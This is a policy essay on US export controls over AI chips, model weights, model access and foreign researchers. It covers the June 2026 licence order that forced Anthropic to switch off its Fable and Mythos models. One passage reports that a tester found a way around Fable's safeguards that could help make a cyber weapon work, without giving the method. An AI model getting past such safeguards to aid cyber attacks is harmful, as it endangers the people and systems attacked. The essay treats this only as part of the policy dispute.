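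The critics' point about lost research money is the weaker of their two while chips are scarce. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that to rise by 75 percent in 2026, according to ABC News. Chip manufacturers could not keep up with demand. A company that can sell every chip it makes loses little when it loses one customer, and IFP warned that making H200s for China could use factory capacity and memory that American buyers need for Blackwells. If the boom ends, the lost Chinese sales will hurt research much as the committee feared.

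Whether the controls are building up Huawei is harder to settle. The bureau admitted in 2023 that they might give Chinese suppliers an opening. Feith replied that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance in chips began long before 2022. Beijing also protects its own chip market. IFP noted that in 2025 Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and another scaled-down Nvidia chip. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American sales would mostly add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's.

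These are good reasons to think that resuming sales would not stop China's effort, but the controls may still have sped it up. A Chinese AI company that cannot rely on Nvidia has a reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips and put up with their faults, which helps Huawei even in years when it would have sold every chip anyway. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, would raise its output of Huawei's AI processors 2.75 times during 2026, from a very small base.

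The government has not weighed the controls' costs against their benefits, as the committee asked. Under the 2018 export control act, officials are to use controls "only after full consideration" of their effect on the economy. In its statement of the 2023 rule's burdens, the bureau estimated 950 extra hours of paperwork a year and gave no figure for lost sales. It said that it took economic concerns into account but that they "cannot deter" it from protecting national security. The benefits may well outweigh the costs, but the government has not published a comparison.

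Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. The administration considered approving a Blackwell chip for China in 2025 after the company lobbied for it, according to IFP (2025). American AI developers and cloud companies, however, gain from the controls because they compete with Chinese firms for customers and scarce chips. Anthropic, one of those developers, has publicly supported the controls. Nvidia has recently softened its position. Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, reported that the company would require the cloud firms it supplies to verify who was using its chips and where, and would support efforts in Congress to limit transfers.

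### Does anyone review the rules?

Officials have rewritten the chip rules almost every year, much more often than they revised the lists the committee studied. But the committee wanted officials to check at each review whether a restriction was still justified. Most of the tightening since 2022 has closed gaps that companies had found, and some of the loosening resulted from bargaining with Beijing. The administration approved the H20 in 2025, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. It also suspended its Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) after Beijing threatened to retaliate. The rule extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own.

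The committee's sunset rule would have made each chip limit lapse unless officials renewed it, but none of the limits works this way. A related rule on supercomputers and chip factories partly reflects the committee's thinking about foreign availability. If a foreign product outside the rule does the same job, officials judge the application case by case instead of presuming refusal. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations on the unusual drafting of the remote-access rule: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

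### Lessons from CoCom

Critics also cite the record of CoCom, the allies' joint export control system during the Cold War. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) conclude from it that controls expand, banned technology gets through anyway, and maintaining the controls sets allies against one another.

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, promised a "small yard, high fence", or strict controls on a few critical technologies. CoCom's founders had also meant to be selective, but its controls grew because Soviet civilian industry supplied the army, presidents used controls to punish Moscow over dissidents and Afghanistan, and members of Congress attacked any sale that seemed to help the Soviet military. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Lind and Mastanduno saw the same growth after 2022,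 with licence requirements for 43 more countries in 2023 and controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment in 2024. Since then controls have expanded less steadily. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and opened the way for H200 sales, and Feith complained that it was on course to blacklist fewer companies in 2026 than in any year for a decade.

The Soviet Union also got around export controls during the Cold War. By the early 1980s it had about a thousand KGB agents stealing foreign technology, and the Pentagon calculated that their work had helped cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in a decade. Lind and Mastanduno argued that the Soviets stayed behind mainly because their economy could not absorb the technology they obtained. Managers at one chemical plant, for example, made the British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A"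 to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Chinese firms, by contrast, learn from foreign technology and improve on it. Huawei lost access to American chips and software under the first Trump administration and recovered with its own operating system.

Feith answered that China is not managing this at the frontier of AI chips, and that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint. Both sides may be right, because chips and the machines that make them are different kinds of goods. In the 1980s Toshiba and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviets milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The owner of such a machine can keep producing with it, whereas a smuggled AI chip adds only its own computing power and does little to help anyone make more chips. China's skill at absorbing technology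 therefore matters most for chipmaking equipment, where the controls are looser.

Those controls also depend most on allies. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar machines. Feith described a similar problem today, with Japanese and Dutch suppliers selling equipment to China and taking business from American firms. He wanted Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would press both countries to adopt American limits and, if they refused, apply American law to foreign products that use American technology. Lind and Mastanduno warned against this because similar pressure caused political crises among the allies during the Cold War. Allies now trade far more with China than they did with the Soviet Union, and feel less threatened by it. If Japan and the Netherlands didn't cooperate, the United States would be restricting alone goods that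 China can buy elsewhere, which the 2009 committee thought self-defeating.

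## Does it hold for AI models, research and researchers?

The Commerce Department first asked how it might control AI itself in November 2018, four years before the chip rules. A new export control act had told it to identify "emerging" technologies, and it sought comments on 14 broad fields, including AI, quantum computing and advanced materials, but excluded fundamental research. It received more than 200 responses. *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’* (Schwarber, 2019) reported that universities, scientific societies and companies all warned against broad controls. Several respondents worried about needing licences for deemed exports, a requirement that the National Venture Capital Association called "a tremendous burden" for start-ups that recruit abroad.

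### What the universities asked for

Five associations, which together represented all the major American research universities and medical schools, answered jointly in COGR's *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019). (COGR is the Council on Governmental Relations, one of the five.) Their tests for a new unilateral control resemble the four conditions of "Beyond Fortress America":

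| The 2009 committee | The universities in 2019 |
|---|---|
| An identifiable military advantage that lasts long enough to field a system | A "specific and identifiable" military or intelligence advantage, with no minimum duration |
| The United States, alone or with allies, can keep the technology from adversaries | No foreign country has the technology or is developing it, and the control would keep it from countries of concern |
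| Costs in proportion to the security benefits | No harm to American research on the technology, and full consideration of the economic effects |
| Periodic re-justification | Regular evaluation, with advice from a technical committee |

The universities asked for stricter limits on controls than the 2009 committee had. The committee would have let the United States control a technology that it shared with its allies, while the universities ruled out a unilateral control if any other country was even developing the technology. They also ruled out any control that would harm American research, where the committee would have weighed the harm against the benefits. Read literally, their tests would have ruled out almost any control on AI, because laboratories in Britain, Canada and China were all developing it. The universities' letter does not cite the 2009 report. It says its tests are distilled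 from the 2018 export control act, which could explain much of their resemblance to the report's.

In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, a letter from a Georgetown University research centre, Matheny (2019) argued more specifically against controlling AI software, including model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. He wrote that software is easy to copy or steal, and that it is hard to define in law, so careful researchers would share too little while others exploited the ambiguity. Controls would also make American laboratories less attractive to the foreign researchers they depended on. He made an exception for tools of censorship and mass surveillance. The point about definition has held up poorly, because the weights of a particular model are a definite set of files. The point about theft still holds, although it is also a reason for developers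 to guard the files better.

James Lewis took a different view of China in CSIS's *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. Cold War officials had asked how close the Soviet Union was to the state of the art and whether it could buy the item elsewhere. Lewis wrote that these were "no longer the right questions to ask". He argued that officials should ask whether they wanted China to have a technology, and whether withholding it would do more harm than good to America's own capabilities. He proposed controls on Chinese military and security users rather than technical thresholds that would soon be out of date.

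Lewis kept some role for foreign availability. A control on something China can already get would still fail his test of weighing harm against good. He used this reasoning when he argued that fundamental research and open-source technology should stay free of controls, and noted that many AI algorithms were already public. He differed from the 2009 committee mainly in giving the buyer's identity as much weight as the item.

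### The June 2026 order

The Biden administration tried to control weights through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule's control list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of certain advanced models but exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that this exemption left most open-source AI outside the controls. The Trump administration abandoned the whole rule in May 2025.

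Thirteen months later the same administration went much further. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, a more advanced model that it let few people use because it feared cyber attacks. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane reported in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

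The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

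About two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. He lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

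### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already used these letters to stop chip sales to China, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

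Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis for Commerce's restrictions weak. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied its restrictions to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited its power under the 2018 act to place interim controls on emerging technologies, which had been the subject of the consultation eight years earlier.

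Commerce could reach foreigners inside the United States only through the deemed-export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user sends questions and receives answers but never sees the weights or the code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein added that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover foreign remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

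The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the rules exempt compiled software from deemed exports even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it, and the Harvard Law Review essay treated distillation as a similar case. Commerce could also argue that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them, which was the fact in dispute.

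A control on the weights alone would have been much safer legally. It would also have applied to few people outside Anthropic's foreign staff, because the weights stay on the company's servers when customers use a model over the internet. Rozenshtein pointed out that the foreign staff might include the people needed to repair the safeguards.

### Did the order help foreign rivals?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the order taught foreign customers not to rely on American AI. The day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and promoted it as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory advertised its model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, Chinese open models had grown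 from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026.

The order cannot explain most of this. Developers take much longer than a day to train a model, so the order at most gave Z.ai a sales pitch. The growth on OpenRouter also began well before June, and cheap, downloadable models would probably have gained users anyway. Still, the two advertisements are good evidence that competitors saw the order as an opportunity, much as European manufacturers had once sold "ITAR-free" satellites.

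William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, arrived at the 2009 committee's slogan, "running faster", without citing its report. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he wrote that strict controls encourage other countries to develop substitutes, while loose ones let technology leak to China and Russia. He thought leaks mattered more now that the United States had an able competitor close behind, and he did not trust technical fixes to last. He settled on running faster by elimination, but a country that follows his advice must still decide what to do about leaks.

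Anthropic told the Associated Press that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of vetting before release. After the letter, refusing looked risky, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the result de facto licensing, "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. The 2009 committee wanted officials to state a rational basis for every restriction, and outsiders cannot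 check whether an unpublished framework has one.

### What the 2009 tests would free

The availability exemption proposed in 2009 would generally cover any model whose developer has published its weights. It would also cover a private model if buyers abroad could get an equivalent without restriction. Officials could control a model such as Mythos as long as no foreign developer offered an equivalent. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 would not have qualified it for the exemption, because GPT-5.5 is also American. But the comparison does make it harder to see what the government gained by blocking only one of the two companies.

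One reason to exempt published weights is that the developer loses control of them once they are public, as Khawam (2026) observed in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Officials therefore have to act at some other point. The AI Diffusion Rule had also exempted published weights.

But the 2009 exemption depends on publication, no matter who publishes. An American company with the world's best model could put it beyond control by posting the weights online, which would create the foreign availability that makes a control useless. To prevent this, officials would have to act before publication. The committee opposed that for unclassified research, though a company's commercial model is probably product development, which the fundamental research exemption does not protect. Courts might also object. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight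 AI Regulation Gauntlet*, found that recent rulings had left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thought it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wanted any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

"Beyond Fortress America" includes an exemption that lets officials control anything covered by standards that a recognised professional body has recommended, even if a foreign equivalent exists. This leaves room for controls on AI models that could help cause a catastrophe. The National Academies committee took its examples of such standards from biology. In 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed laboratory practices for gene-splicing, and a federal advisory board later proposed a definition of research that others could directly misapply to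 threaten public health.

Some AI models may now fit that definition. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all disclosed models whose biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts. A biosecurity body could recommend that developers keep the weights of such models private, and the government could base an export control on that recommendation. A developer's own safety policy probably would not count as a professional standard. The committee also wanted health technologies to reach legitimate researchers everywhere, and a model that helps design a pathogen may also help design the vaccine. A control on access would have to distinguish legitimate researchers from people who would misuse the model, which the June order did not do.

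### Foreign researchers

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained in other countries, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo cited by Graylin and Rosenwasser. They also say that as many as 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. In the wider field, the figure is about 58 percent for computer scientists and mathematicians with doctorates, according to the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024).

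Graylin and Rosenwasser overstated the effect of a ban on foreign nationals when they concluded that it would lock most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models. Many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, and the June order did not apply to them. It would have most affected recent arrivals on temporary visas.

Visa policy has moved away from what the 2009 committee proposed. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. In September 2025 he required a $100,000 payment with each new petition for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, if the worker was outside the country. The 2020 ban was at least aimed at a security risk. The payment is a very poorly targeted security measure, because it is the same for a Canadian engineer as for a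 Chinese engineer with military connections.

Earlier limits on H-1B visas give some evidence of what such measures do. Peri and colleagues (2014) found that in cities where employers had more applications refused, American citizens later held fewer computing jobs and graduates' wages grew more slowly. The government allocated visas by lottery in 2007 and 2008, so luck partly decided which cities lost workers, which makes it less likely that the refusals simply tracked cities already in decline. Glennon (2024) found that companies unable to get visas moved jobs abroad and cut their research spending in the United States. Both studies, which the National Academies summarised, support the 2009 committee's fear that keeping researchers out sends the work elsewhere.

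Other findings in the same literature are weaker. In one study, every ten science and engineering bachelor's degrees awarded to foreign students were associated with fifteen additional degrees for Americans. The study suggests that colleges popular with foreign students also spend more on those subjects, which could explain both numbers. None of this research measures what happens to a frontier AI laboratory, where losing a few people might matter far more than the average H-1B refusal.

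### Espionage and return

Supporters of restriction point to what researchers can take home. According to Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm, China recruited at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, between 1987 and 2021 to continue military research in China. The National Academies listed risks that earlier reports had identified, including researchers on American grants who fail to disclose foreign posts and funding, and the diversion of American research to Chinese defence programmes. The 2009 committee wanted American scientists to vouch for visa applicants, but a colleague who can judge an applicant's science is unlikely to know whether a government will later recruit or coerce the applicant.

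The most quoted figure for the damage is unreliable. The FBI has put the yearly cost to the American economy of Chinese counterfeiting, software piracy and theft of trade secrets at $225 billion to $600 billion. The low figure is roughly the sum of three estimates made by a private commission in 2017:

$180 billion (trade secrets) + $29 billion (counterfeits) + $18 billion (software) = $227 billion

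The trade-secret estimate is simply 1 percent of national income, or 3 percent for the high figure. The National Academies noted that the whole country spends about 3 percent on research and development, so the high figure implies that thieves take secrets worth as much as all of that spending. A separate CSIS estimate put losses to Chinese cyber espionage at $20 billion to $30 billion a year. A government training course for federally funded researchers nevertheless included the $600 billion figure, although almost none of it concerns universities. The Academies found claims that universities were giving away large amounts of publicly funded research "by and large groundless".

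That finding is less reassuring about AI companies. University scientists publish most of what they learn, so China can read it without recruiting anyone. A company such as Anthropic keeps its weights and many of its training methods secret, and an employee who leaves with them could save a rival years of work. Lewis preferred to address this risk with company security and more counter-espionage, because he thought the United States gained more from Chinese students and engineers than it lost. He may well be right, but the Los Alamos count can't show this because it covers only the scientists who went back, not those who stayed and worked for the United States.
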